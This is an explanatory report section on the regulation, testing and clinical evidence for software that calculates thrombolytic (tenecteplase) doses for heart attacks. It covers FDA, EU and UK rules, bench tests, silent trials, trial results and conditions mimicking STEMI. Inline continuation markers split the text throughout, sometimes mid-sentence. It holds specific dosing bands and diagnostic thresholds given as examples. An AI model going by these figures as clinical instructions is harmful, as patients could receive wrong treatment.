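Having a doctor read the ECG and type in the findings may not avoid this result, because it addresses only criteria 1 and 2. In example 22, software combines ST elevation or depression from a written ECG report with laboratory results for cardiac enzymes to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. FDA does not object to the inputs, but it classes the software as a device under criteria 3 and 4 because the output is a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision.

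Example 26 is closer still to a dosing program. A radiologist scores the head CT of a patient with a suspected stroke, and software uses the score to indicate whether the doctor should start a specific drug. Example 29 concerns digoxin, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The software combines symptoms, an earlier diagnosis and the level of digoxin in the blood, then indicates an antidote for patients at high risk. Both programs use findings that someone has already interpreted or measured to point to one urgent drug treatment, and FDA classes both as devices. A program that returned "tenecteplase 45 mg" from typed ECG findings, weight and age would be hard to distinguish from them.

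A much simpler calculator might avoid regulation by another route. FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, indicates that the agency probably won't enforce device rules for simple calculations that clinicians use routinely, such as body mass index or the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness. FDA probably will regulate software that analyses a patient's data and gives a specific output for treatment, such as a radiotherapy dosage plan. A tool that only converted a patient's weight into a dose in milligrams would resemble a paper chart, but one that also used ECG findings and contraindications to decide who should receive the drug would not.

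That leniency comes from FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which was still current in early September 2026. The law firm Covington had reported that FDA planned to revise the policy during the fiscal year ending that month.

### The exception for a single recommendation

In 2022, FDA interpreted criterion 3 as requiring a list of options. Covington observes that developers therefore seemed to need to display several treatments even when only one made clinical sense. The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. This policy, called enforcement discretion, does not change the software's legal status as a device.

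The exception excuses only a failure of criterion 3, so it doesn't cover the ECG-reading program, which fails all four criteria, or the typed-findings program, which also fails criterion 4. FDA illustrates the effect of urgency with pairs of otherwise similar products. It would not enforce the rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency makes the same distinction between software that recommends care for chronic low back pain and software for acute back pain after an injury.

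FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online briefing on 11 March, explains the 24-hour example. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said that a single output was appropriate there, but the clinician would not have enough time to consider its basis. He added that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails criterion 4. It is much harder to argue that thrombolysis software meets the criterion, because time targets for thrombolysis can be as short as NHS Grampian's 10 minutes.

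One dose is also probably not always the only appropriate option. For an 80-year-old, a doctor may have to choose between a full and a half dose, or between giving the drug and transferring the patient for PCI when they might just arrive in time. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

### Order sets and the problem of urgency

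FDA's list of exempt software includes order sets, such as a group of standard orders for admission to critical care. The clinician chooses from the orders, which satisfies criterion 3. Houston Methodist's tenecteplase form fits this description because the doctor has to pick the weight band.

But FDA treats everything on that list as exempt only if it also meets criterion 4. That applies even to advice on using a drug in line with its current FDA-approved label, another entry that might seem to cover a dosing program. A literal reading of this condition would make a tenecteplase order set a device, because a doctor uses it for a critical, time-sensitive decision.

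There is a reasonable case against that reading. The dose comes entirely from a five-row table, which a doctor can check against the patient's weight in seconds. Patients entering critical care often need urgent treatment too, yet FDA lists order sets for them. At the March briefing, FDA said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The argument is stronger for the dose than for the decision to give the drug, which takes longer to check. The guidance does not settle the point, so a hospital that wants certainty would have to ask FDA.

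A small change to the form could weaken the case for exemption. If the software took the patient's weight from the record and preselected the 80 to 90 kg row, the doctor would be accepting one proposed dose instead of choosing from five. The form would then work much like the typed-findings program.

### Why lawyers read the update differently

In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated time-critical software as failing criterion 3. Critics objected that the statute does not mention urgency in that criterion. On 6 January 2026, FDA removed most of the language about urgency from criterion 3 and put the restriction under criterion 4. It fits the statute better there, because criterion 4 concerns independent review, which takes time.

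Some commentary emphasised the removal. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* gives it its own heading, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the update as allowing more products onto the market without FDA review. But Covington concluded that FDA's approach to time-critical software had not changed. Both assessments are fair, but they apply to different products. The update may help a program that suggests an antibiotic, but not one that proposes a thrombolytic.

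Inconsistent drafting added to the confusion. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reported that the 6 January text still excluded time-critical software under criterion 3 in at least one place. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* described the restriction as spread across criteria 3 and 4. FDA deleted the leftover criterion 3 wording on 29 January, but several examples still mention urgency in the same sentence as "Criterion 3 or 4". Danielle Faruq, another official at the March briefing, confirmed that urgency now counts only under criterion 4.

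Cooley also describes software with a single recommendation as potentially "non-device", although FDA still considers it a device and chooses not to enforce the rules. The firm's stronger criticism is that FDA supports its claim about automation bias with only one aerospace paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. That may be a reason for FDA to reconsider its policy, but developers still have to plan for the current one.

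### What FDA has required of a similar product

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, and stays there unless the agency moves it to a lower class. The closest precedent for a dosing program is software that advises on intravenous fluids. FDA's *Product Classification* describes this fluid software as shipped on a patient monitor.

Edwards Lifesciences makes software that analyses cardiovascular vital signs and predicts how a patient will respond to fluid. The company applied to FDA in June 2019, and in November 2020 FDA placed the software in class II, which combines general rules with requirements specific to that type of device. FDA's *Classification of the Adjunctive Open Loop Fluid Therapy Recommender* (2024) later added the decision to federal regulations. The software is not meant to direct treatment on its own, and clinicians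 must also consider other information.

Two of the three risks FDA identifies involve over-reliance on a recommendation that is wrong because of a software error or inaccurate input. To control the risks, the agency calls for software verification, hazard analysis, clinical performance testing, labelling and an assessment of how people use the product. Later manufacturers can use a shorter route, called 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

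A thrombolytic program would probably raise the same concerns, but FDA might not place it in class II. Staff can stop a fluid infusion but not a tenecteplase bolus, so FDA might want stronger clinical evidence before allowing a program to propose one.

A drug company that supplied its own dosing app would have further duties. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) reports that FDA's final guidance, dated 20 October, treats what such an app displays about the drug as drug labelling, whether or not the app is a device. If the app is essential to using the drug safely, FDA should review certain changes to its content before the company makes them.

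FDA is also working on rules for generative AI, which includes language models. At the March briefing, FDA said that software using a language model could meet criterion 4 if it let the clinician review the basis for its recommendations. In August, the agency published a discussion paper that proposed judging the risk of generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Software that starts an order set without a person is at the most autonomous end of that scale. FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

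### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a patient. European law has no equivalent of the four American criteria. Also in 2017, in a case brought by Philips and the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice held that a function of prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court was applying an older directive, but the regulation keeps the test of medical purpose.

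Both the ECG-reading program and the typed-findings program would therefore count as devices. An order set that only displays the same table for every patient is more likely to fall outside the regulation.

Rule 11 of the regulation assigns software to a risk class according to the harm that a decision based on it could cause:

- Class IIa is the starting point for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
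- Class IIb applies if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery.
- Class III applies if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

A wrong thrombolytic dose can kill, so the plain wording of the EU's classification rule points to class III. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, how strongly the software influences the decision also matters, so a developer has some room to argue for class IIb. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

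The AI Act adds duties if the program is an AI system, such as a neural network that reads ECGs. A dose table written entirely by people probably isn't an AI system, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have defined. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment.

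Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for the review.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date for uses that the Act lists separately is 2 December 2027. These uses include emergency patient triage, so an app that also ranked patients by urgency might have to comply by the earlier date.

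In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would put some software in lower risk classes and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. Until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the reform, developers have to plan for the existing Rule 11 and the 2028 date.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives. In its guidance, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gives dose calculation as an example of decision support that usually counts as a device. But the 2002 regulations have no equivalent of Rule 11. Software that diagnoses a heart attack directly from the ECG would be at least class IIa, while a calculator working from typed findings may fall into class I, where manufacturers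 generally declare their own compliance.

The same calculator could therefore be class III in Dublin and class I in London. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. For several years the MHRA has planned to move more software in Great Britain into higher classes. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale have applied there since June 2025.

In England, two NHS clinical safety standards also apply to health software, even when it is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

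For a tenecteplase order form, the hazard log might include an empty weight field, a stroke protocol opened by mistake, or a half-dose table loaded as the default. The hospital would record how it controls each hazard and what risk remains. No outside body has to approve the form, so its safety depends heavily on whether the hospital's safety officer knows how staff use it during an emergency.

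## Testing the software before and after it goes live

A hospital that builds its own tenecteplase form may never have to show its test results to a regulator, so it has to decide how much testing is enough. Testing usually begins where a mistake can't reach a patient. Testers check the dose logic at a desk, then run the program on past patients' records, and then on current patients' data without showing anyone the results. Staff then start using it under supervision, and the hospital continues to audit it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of software for choosing heart rhythm drugs, adds a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing. Few programs that influence heart attack treatment have been tested in such a trial.

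### Desk tests of the dose logic

In a bench test, testers enter made-up patients whose correct doses they already know. Someone other than the programmer, ideally a pharmacist, should work out those doses from the written protocol. If the programmer takes them from the code, any misreading of the protocol will be in both the program and the test, so the test will pass.

Most mistakes in a dose table occur at its boundary values. The examples below use five weight bands and a protocol that halves the dose for patients aged 75 or over. The patient is 60 unless the row gives an age.

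| Invented patient | Correct result | Mistake the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9 kg, then 60 kg | 30 mg, then 35 mg | The program rounds the weight first, or puts 60 kg in the lower band |
| 69.995 kg | 35 mg | The table has a gap between two rows |
| 89.9 kg, then 90 kg | 45 mg, then 50 mg | The top band starts in the wrong place |
| 80 kg, on the day before the 75th birthday, then on the birthday | 45 mg, then 22.5 mg | The program works out age from the year of birth alone |
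| "154" in the kilogram field, with an earlier weight of 70 kg on record | A warning, and no dose until someone confirms the weight | The program accepts pounds as kilograms |
| No weight | No dose | An empty field counts as zero, or as the heaviest band |
| No answer about previous brain haemorrhage | A request for the answer | An unanswered question counts as "no" |

The hospital also has to read its own protocol closely for the age test, because "over 75" and "75 or over" lead to different doses for patients who are 75.

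Because a table lookup is predictable, testers can check it across the full range of weights and ages instead of using a few examples. Weights from 30 to 200 kg in steps of 0.1 kg and ages from 18 to 110 in whole years give about 158,000 combinations, which a computer can run in seconds. Testers can compare the results with those of a second program that someone else wrote from the same protocol, and check simple rules, such as that the dose never falls as weight rises. They cannot test a neural network that reads ECGs or a language model that reads notes this completely, because the possible inputs are practically endless.

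Testers need to check the whole product, not only the function that calculates the dose. They need to run it on the real ambulance tablet and disconnect the network halfway through. They also need to switch between two open patient records, because a correct 45 mg dose is dangerous if it appears under the previous patient's name.

### Past patients, then silent running

The next test uses records of local patients. These should include patients whom doctors considered for thrombolysis but decided not to treat, to check whether the program recommends against treatment when it should. The reviewers compare each result with the dose the protocol required, since the dose the patient received may have been wrong.

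High overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors in a small group of patients. Suppose that 20 of 500 past patients weighed less than 60 kg and the program gave half of them the wrong dose. If every other dose was correct, its overall accuracy would be 98%. The hospital therefore needs separate results for light patients, older patients, women and patients with estimated weights, and for each ambulance service and model of ECG machine.

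Old records also make the task look easier than it is. The weight on file may come from a ward scale the day after the injection, although the crew had only a guess when they gave it. Reviewers can limit the program to data that staff had entered before the injection, but running it on new patients as they arrive is a more realistic test.

In a silent trial, the program processes patients' data in real time, but the clinicians treating them can't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on a held-back part of the original data, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. That is no better than guessing, and it happened because the model classed every kidney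 as obstructed.

The main cause of the failure was the image format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which look much the same to a person. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the area rose to about 0.85. They had first suspected differences between the patients, as the new ones were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. After they retrained the model, it scored above 0.90 on a second group of new patients. A hospital that changed its ECG machines, or the way it exports their tracings, could cause a similar failure in a program that reads ECGs.

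Kwong and colleagues also checked the final model by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area. They report that it detected every obstructed kidney in girls, but the second group contained only six. A model with a true detection rate of 61% would still have a 5% chance of detecting all six. A hospital that tests its program on six patients under 60 kg learns equally little about how well it works for patients of that weight.

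A dosing program's silent log should record the recommendation, the data available at that moment, how long the program took and what staff gave. It should also count the patients for whom the program could not calculate a dose. Before the test starts, the hospital has to set a rule for phoning the team if someone watching the log sees that a patient is about to receive a dangerous dose, because keeping silent to protect the experiment would be indefensible. The hospital also needs to record every call.

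Silent running can supply evidence for the English safety standards. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS trust silently ran software that flags suspicious chest X-rays and used the findings to prepare its DCB0160 safety case. But there is no agreed standard for such trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer compared the outputs with what was wrong with the patients. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Melissa McCradden, who worked on the review, says she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

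### How little 300 clean cases prove

If the program has run for 300 patients without recommending a wrong dose, its true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct doses in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make such a run even less likely, so statisticians treat 1% as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result.

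The same reasoning works for any number of patients, n:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The "rule of three" uses the number 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. It is accurate enough when there are more than 30 patients.

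Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error. A rural hospital that gives thrombolysis to 30 heart attack patients a year would need a century to reach that number. Hospitals using the same version can pool their cases, and the exhaustive bench test checks the arithmetic much better than patient cases can. Counting error-free cases matters most for mistakes that a bench test can't reproduce, such as a crew member typing a weight into the wrong record. The calculation is valid only if future patients resemble past ones and someone would have noticed a wrong dose.

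Waiting for injuries is a slow way to find a fault in dosing software. About 1 in 100 patients bleed into the brain after a correct dose, so three such bleeds among 300 patients would not suggest a fault. If faulty software doubled that rate to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Audits should therefore count wrong recommendations, including those that staff caught in time.

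### The supervised start and the audit that follows

A silent trial shows what the program would have recommended, but not what people do with its recommendations. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a paper on software that carries out laboratory tasks, proposes a pilot in which a person approves the software's actions, the software has limited permissions and staff have a tested fallback. For tenecteplase, a cautious pilot might cover one emergency department during hours when a pharmacist is present. The doctor would look up the dose on paper before seeing the program's answer, and a reviewer would check every case the same day. The fallback would be the paper table, which staff should practise using with the program switched off.

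Once the pilot ends, auditors need to know which version of the software produced each recommendation. The dose table, the ECG algorithm, the eligibility rules and the screen layout can all change separately, so the log needs a version number for each. Researchers often omit even the model's version. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 131 studies of commercial software for eye images, and only 35 gave it.

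A new version also has a weaker statistical record, because three hundred error-free cases with the old ECG algorithm do not count towards the new one. How much to retest depends on the change. After an edit to the dose table, the testers can rerun all 158,000 invented patients the same afternoon, but a new ECG algorithm requires another silent period.

Incident reports can include details that the log can't, such as a nurse noticing that the weight belonged to another patient. The hospital also needs to know how often staff used the program, because five reports from 50 uses is a much higher rate than five from 5,000. If there are no reports, it may only be because nobody had time to write one.

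Little published guidance covers what to do with this information. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of frameworks for introducing medical AI. Of these, 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after the software was in use. Thresholds for action were often vague or missing. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of how medical AI performs after development, and few of those monitored software in live use. They conclude that monitoring is more useful when it leads to a defined corrective step.

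For a bolus that nobody can take back, the hospital should write those steps before the first patient. Its conditions might include:

- If the program shows one wrong dose without a warning, every site using that version switches it off until someone finds the cause.
- If the protocol or the supplied product changes, the program stays off until it has passed the bench tests again.
- If the share of patients with a missing or estimated weight rises well above the level in the pilot, the safety officer reviews the cases within a week.

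The hospital also has to name a person who can switch the program off at three in the morning without asking the manufacturer.

### The Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument in 28 hospitals

All these tests can show that a program works as intended, but not that patients do better when doctors use it. No published randomised trial appears to have tested software that calculates a thrombolytic dose for a heart attack. The closest trial tested the Thrombolytic Predictive Instrument, which printed a patient's predicted risks, with and without the drug, at the top of the ECG.

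*Use of the electrocardiograph-based thrombolytic predictive instrument* (Selker, Beshansky and Griffith, 2002) reports a trial in emergency departments at 28 American hospitals over 22 months. The investigators randomised 1,197 patients who had a heart attack with ST elevation. The electrocardiograph printed the predictions for 587 of them but not for the other 610. The table shows how many received a thrombolytic.

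| Patients | Number | Without the predictions | With the predictions | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,197 | 60.5% | 62.1% | 0.2 |
| Inferior heart attack (lower wall) | 732 | 61.1% | 67.6% | 0.03 |
| Anterior heart attack (front wall) | 465 | 59.5% | 53.9% | Above 0.2 |
| Women | 398 | 48.1% | 58.2% | 0.03 |
| Doctor consulted by telephone | 271 | 47.3% | 63.2% | 0.01 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05. The overall difference of 1.6 percentage points was not significant. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 7 points higher. The tool also did not significantly change the share of patients who received the drug within an hour (52.5% without it and 53.3% with it) or the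 share who had either thrombolysis or a catheter procedure (67.6% and 70.3%).

The investigators nevertheless concluded that the instrument increased treatment in groups that doctors often miss, and when the deciding doctor was off site. They reported the gains as relative increases, of up to 34% for patients with an off-site doctor. Their conclusion does not mention the fall in anterior heart attacks.

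### Whether to believe the subgroups

When a trial finds no overall effect but one subgroup gains, the rest usually show no gain or a loss. If the women in this trial were split evenly between the two groups, the treatment rate among men fell from about 67% to 64%. So if the tool helped women, it may also have discouraged treatment in men. Both differences could also be due to chance.

The more subgroups researchers examine, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. If a tool has no effect and researchers test ten independent subgroups, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach significance. It is better to test whether the effect in one subgroup differs from the effect in everyone else. A rough version of that test, using the published percentages and assuming even splits, gives P values of about 0.04 for the location of the heart attack, 0.03 for sex and 0.007 for telephone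 consultation. Only the telephone result would remain significant after a correction for several comparisons.

The telephone result deserves to be taken more seriously for two other reasons. The investigators gave off-site doctors as one of their reasons for running the trial, and the tool could plausibly help these doctors. They can't see the patient or the tracing, but they hear a probability of death with and without the drug. The finding still rests on 271 patients, and nobody has repeated it.

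The result by heart attack location is harder to explain. The investigators suggest that the tool had little effect where treatment rates were already high, but doctors treated anterior and inferior heart attacks about equally often without it. Anterior heart attacks usually damage more muscle, so these patients have more to gain from the drug. If the fall in their treatment rate from 59.5% to 53.9% was real, the tool made them less likely to receive it.

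The American College of Cardiology raises a more basic objection in its summary of the trial, which is that the instrument ignored contraindications and the investigators did not report how many patients were suitable for treatment. Some of the 40% who were not given the drug may have had a good reason, such as a recent stroke. A higher treatment rate is an improvement only if the additional patients were suitable, and the trial can't show whether they were. Its main measures were treatment rates and times, so it also does not establish whether the instrument prevented any deaths or caused any haemorrhages.

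### Saving minutes with AI-read ECGs

More recent trials tested software that speeds up diagnosis. The largest is ARISE, a Taiwanese trial of 43,234 patients in which an AI reading of the ECG alerted doctors to a suspected STEMI. The trial assigned patients by date, so the system was active on some days and not on others. Doctors treating the control group had a conventional automatic reading from the ECG machine.

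2 Minute Medicine reports that the median time from arrival in the emergency department to opening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. When the investigators included patients already in hospital and measured from the ECG, the time fell from 83.6 to 78 minutes. Both differences were significant. How well the heart pumped afterwards, peak blood levels of two markers of muscle damage and length of stay did not differ significantly.

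Only 145 of the trial's many patients had a STEMI, 77 in the AI group and 68 in the control group, according to MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner* (2023). They were all at one hospital, with 20 cardiologists who knew which group each patient was in. That number of STEMI patients is enough to detect a saving of several minutes, but not a difference in deaths. Chin-Sheng Lin, who led the trial, said he thought saving nine minutes would save lives, but that a larger study would have to establish this.

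*AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* uses a 7.5% relative rise in one-year deaths for each 30-minute delay to argue that AI should shorten the time to treatment. If the delay causes the extra deaths, treating patients 14 minutes sooner would lower the one-year risk of death by about 3.5%, for example from 10% to 9.65%. A trial would need more than 100,000 STEMI patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. Failing to find fewer deaths among 145 patients is therefore no evidence against the system, and the faster treatment is only indirect evidence that patients benefit.

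Smaller studies with weaker designs also report time savings. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction* compared 57 patients from before an alarm system began with 32 from afterwards. The median time from the ECG to activating the catheter laboratory fell from six minutes to four. Other changes at the hospital over the same period could have contributed.

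In *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, ambulance crews in Taiwan received an AI reading in an average of 37 seconds, while crews from other fire stations waited an average of 113 seconds for a doctor. The doctors' times varied so widely that a few very long waits probably account for much of the gap. Avoiding those waits may matter more to a remote crew than the average time saved.

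These time savings do not transfer directly to thrombolysis. If a false alarm from the AI sends a patient for PCI, the cardiologist sees on the X-ray that the artery is open before treating it, but a patient given tenecteplase has no such check. Greater sensitivity can also bring more false alarms. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a study of 1,524 patients in Busan, South Korea, the AI caught 96.7% of STEMIs and doctors reading alone caught 68.3%, but the AI wrongly flagged 24% of the other ECGs, compared with about 16% for the doctors.

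### Better care without better outcomes

The RAPIDx AI trial in South Australia was large enough to look for effects on patients' health. It tested software that interprets blood levels of troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. A ruptured plaque can raise the level, but so can sepsis, kidney disease or hard exercise. The software estimated the probability of each type of damage and recommended further care.

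The investigators randomised 12 emergency departments, six urban and six rural, and gave half of them the software. Randomising whole hospitals, called cluster randomisation, prevents doctors from applying what they learn from the software to patients in the control group. However, the 12 hospitals can differ in many ways besides whether they have the software.

The main analysis in the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024) included 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. Within six months, 26.0% of patients at hospitals with the software had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem, compared with 26.4% at the other hospitals. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly such events occurred, was 0.99 (95%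 confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14), so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

The software changed which drugs and tests doctors ordered. Among patients whom it classed as having a plaque-related heart attack, 82% received a statin at hospitals with the software and 68% elsewhere. Among the other patients, 5.2% had an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries at hospitals with the software and 9.4% elsewhere. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports that, among patients sent straight home, 40 of 4,664 died or had a heart attack within 30 days at hospitals with the software, compared with 48 of 4,350 elsewhere.

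Several things may explain why better prescribing did not reduce events. Six months is a short time for a statin to take effect, and many of the patients, whose average age was 75, had illnesses that a more accurate diagnosis would not cure. Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes* (2024) reports that Derek Chew, the senior investigator, told a press conference that software can improve the diagnosis, but that showing the result to clinicians had not improved outcomes.

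When the investigators in this trial left out 165 patients with STEMI, cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks were less frequent at hospitals with the software (hazard ratio 0.81, P = 0.048). Medicom, which covered the conference, describes this analysis as exploratory, and it calls for the same caution as the subgroups in the 2002 trial. It also excludes the patients who might need a thrombolytic.

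The wider evidence has the same gap. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues reviewed 31 randomised trials, updating their search in April 2026. AI significantly improved the main measure in 22 of the trials, but this measure was mostly a step in care, such as timing or diagnosis. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias. In a pooled analysis, decision support based on medical images reduced major cardiovascular events by 26%, but the reviewers had low or very low certainty in all their pooled results.

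### Trials under way

The trial most relevant to thrombolysis is EARLY-OPEN, which Shenyang Northern Hospital in China began in September 2025. It is due to enrol 3,356 patients aged 18 to 80 who are unlikely to have PCI within 120 minutes of diagnosis. Tundra Space's *Early Thrombolysis Guided by AI-Assisted App in Patients With STEMI*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a cluster-randomised trial that uses tenecteplase and is due to finish in July 2029. FindATrial's *AI-guided early thrombolysis for people with STEMI* lists outcomes including the time from first symptoms to restored blood flow, heart muscle saved and complications.

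EARLY-OPEN could show whether an app gets the drug to patients sooner and whether they do better as a result. It will be harder to tell which part of the app was responsible, since the control hospitals go without its staff training, route planning and quality checks as well as its AI. ClinicalTrials.Veeva records that patients with contraindications can't take part, so the results will not show how well the app handles such cases. The trial is also unlikely to settle the risk of bleeding into the brain. At a rate of 1%, each group of about 1,700 patients would have about 17 haemorrhages, too few to detect even a doubling reliably.

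In Switzerland, Cardiocentro Ticino is recruiting 500 patients for a randomised trial of an AI that looks for blocked arteries on ECGs without the classic signs of STEMI, according to Decentrialz's *Ticino Artificial InTelligence integrAtioN for Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*. The investigators will measure the time to a catheter procedure and the peak troponin level, which reflects how much heart muscle has died and so is closer to a health outcome than time alone. The Shanghai study of an app linking ambulances and hospitals is observational. Chen and colleagues will use four years of records to match similar patients with and without the app, although matching can only account for recorded differences. They will also look for a change in the trend after the app's introduction.

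## Confirming the diagnosis and the choice of thrombolysis

A dose calculation does not check the diagnosis, so before reviewing the dose, the clinician has to decide whether a clot has probably blocked a coronary artery and whether a thrombolytic is the right way to reopen it.

### The recording and the patient

The clinician matches the name and time on the tracing to the patient, then judges whether the tracing is good enough to read. In a French pilot study, *Assessment of the Technical Interpretability of Prehospital ECGs*, 107 of 118 ambulance ECGs identified the patient properly and 102 were free of interference. Only 87 met the overall technical standard, and pass rates were lower for the chest leads.

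Swapped arm electrodes usually turn lead I upside down, and chest electrodes placed too high can change the shape of the tracing. Staff can move the electrodes and record again within a minute or two, but the program then has to start again from the new tracing.

The clinician reads the ECG next, preferably before seeing the program's interpretation, which can sway their own. Criteria for STEMI differ. Queensland Health requires ST elevation of at least 1 mm in two neighbouring limb leads or 2 mm in two neighbouring chest leads. The international definition requires 1 mm in most leads, but in V2 and V3, two leads over the front of the heart, it requires 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men aged 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A woman with 1.6 mm in V2 and V3 therefore meets the international definition but not Queensland's, so a clinician who disagrees with a program needs to know which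 criteria it uses.

Queensland's form also requires a history that makes a heart attack likely, with continuing pain. Thrombolysis has a limit of 12 hours from onset, but the time of onset can be uncertain, and a program that accepts only one time cannot record this uncertainty. For example, a man who wakes in pain at six may have been ill since midnight, and pain that has come and gone all day has no single starting point.

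The next item on the form is ST elevation on two ECGs recorded more than 10 minutes apart. The second ECG may show that the artery has reopened, or show ST elevation that had not developed by the time of the first. But the wait takes all of the 10 minutes NHS Grampian allows between first contact and injection. It fits more easily within Queensland's 30-minute target, especially if an ambulance crew recorded the first ECG.

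### Conditions that imitate STEMI

Many conditions other than a blocked artery raise the ST segment. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) reviewed 304 patients for whom staff at a Houston hospital had activated the catheter laboratory. The activation was a false alarm in 38.8% of them, most often because of thickened heart muscle or ECG changes after a cardiac arrest.

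The researchers also ran the ECGs through Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. It is designed to detect occlusion myocardial infarction, a heart attack caused by a blocked or nearly blocked artery, whether or not the ST segment is raised. Sharkey, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, applied it to 2,523 activations at three American centres. The table lists results from both studies alongside the usual bedside clues.

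| Condition | Clues against a blocked artery | Queen of Hearts result |
|---|---|---|
| Pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) | ST elevation in most leads; sharp pain that worsens on lying down or breathing in | Reported an occlusion in 67% of 27 patients whose heart muscle was also inflamed |
| Early repolarisation (a harmless variant) | A notch at the J point; no change from older ECGs or on repeat recording | No separate result |
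| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | Very tall or deep spikes; long-standing high blood pressure | Correctly ruled out an occlusion in 15 of 17 patients |
| Old infarction | Deep Q waves; the same ST elevation on older ECGs | Reported an occlusion in 87% of 30 patients with hearts weakened by coronary disease, a related group |
| Takotsubo syndrome (sudden weakening of the heart, often after severe stress) | A recent shock or illness, often in an older woman | Reported an occlusion in 78% of 63 patients |

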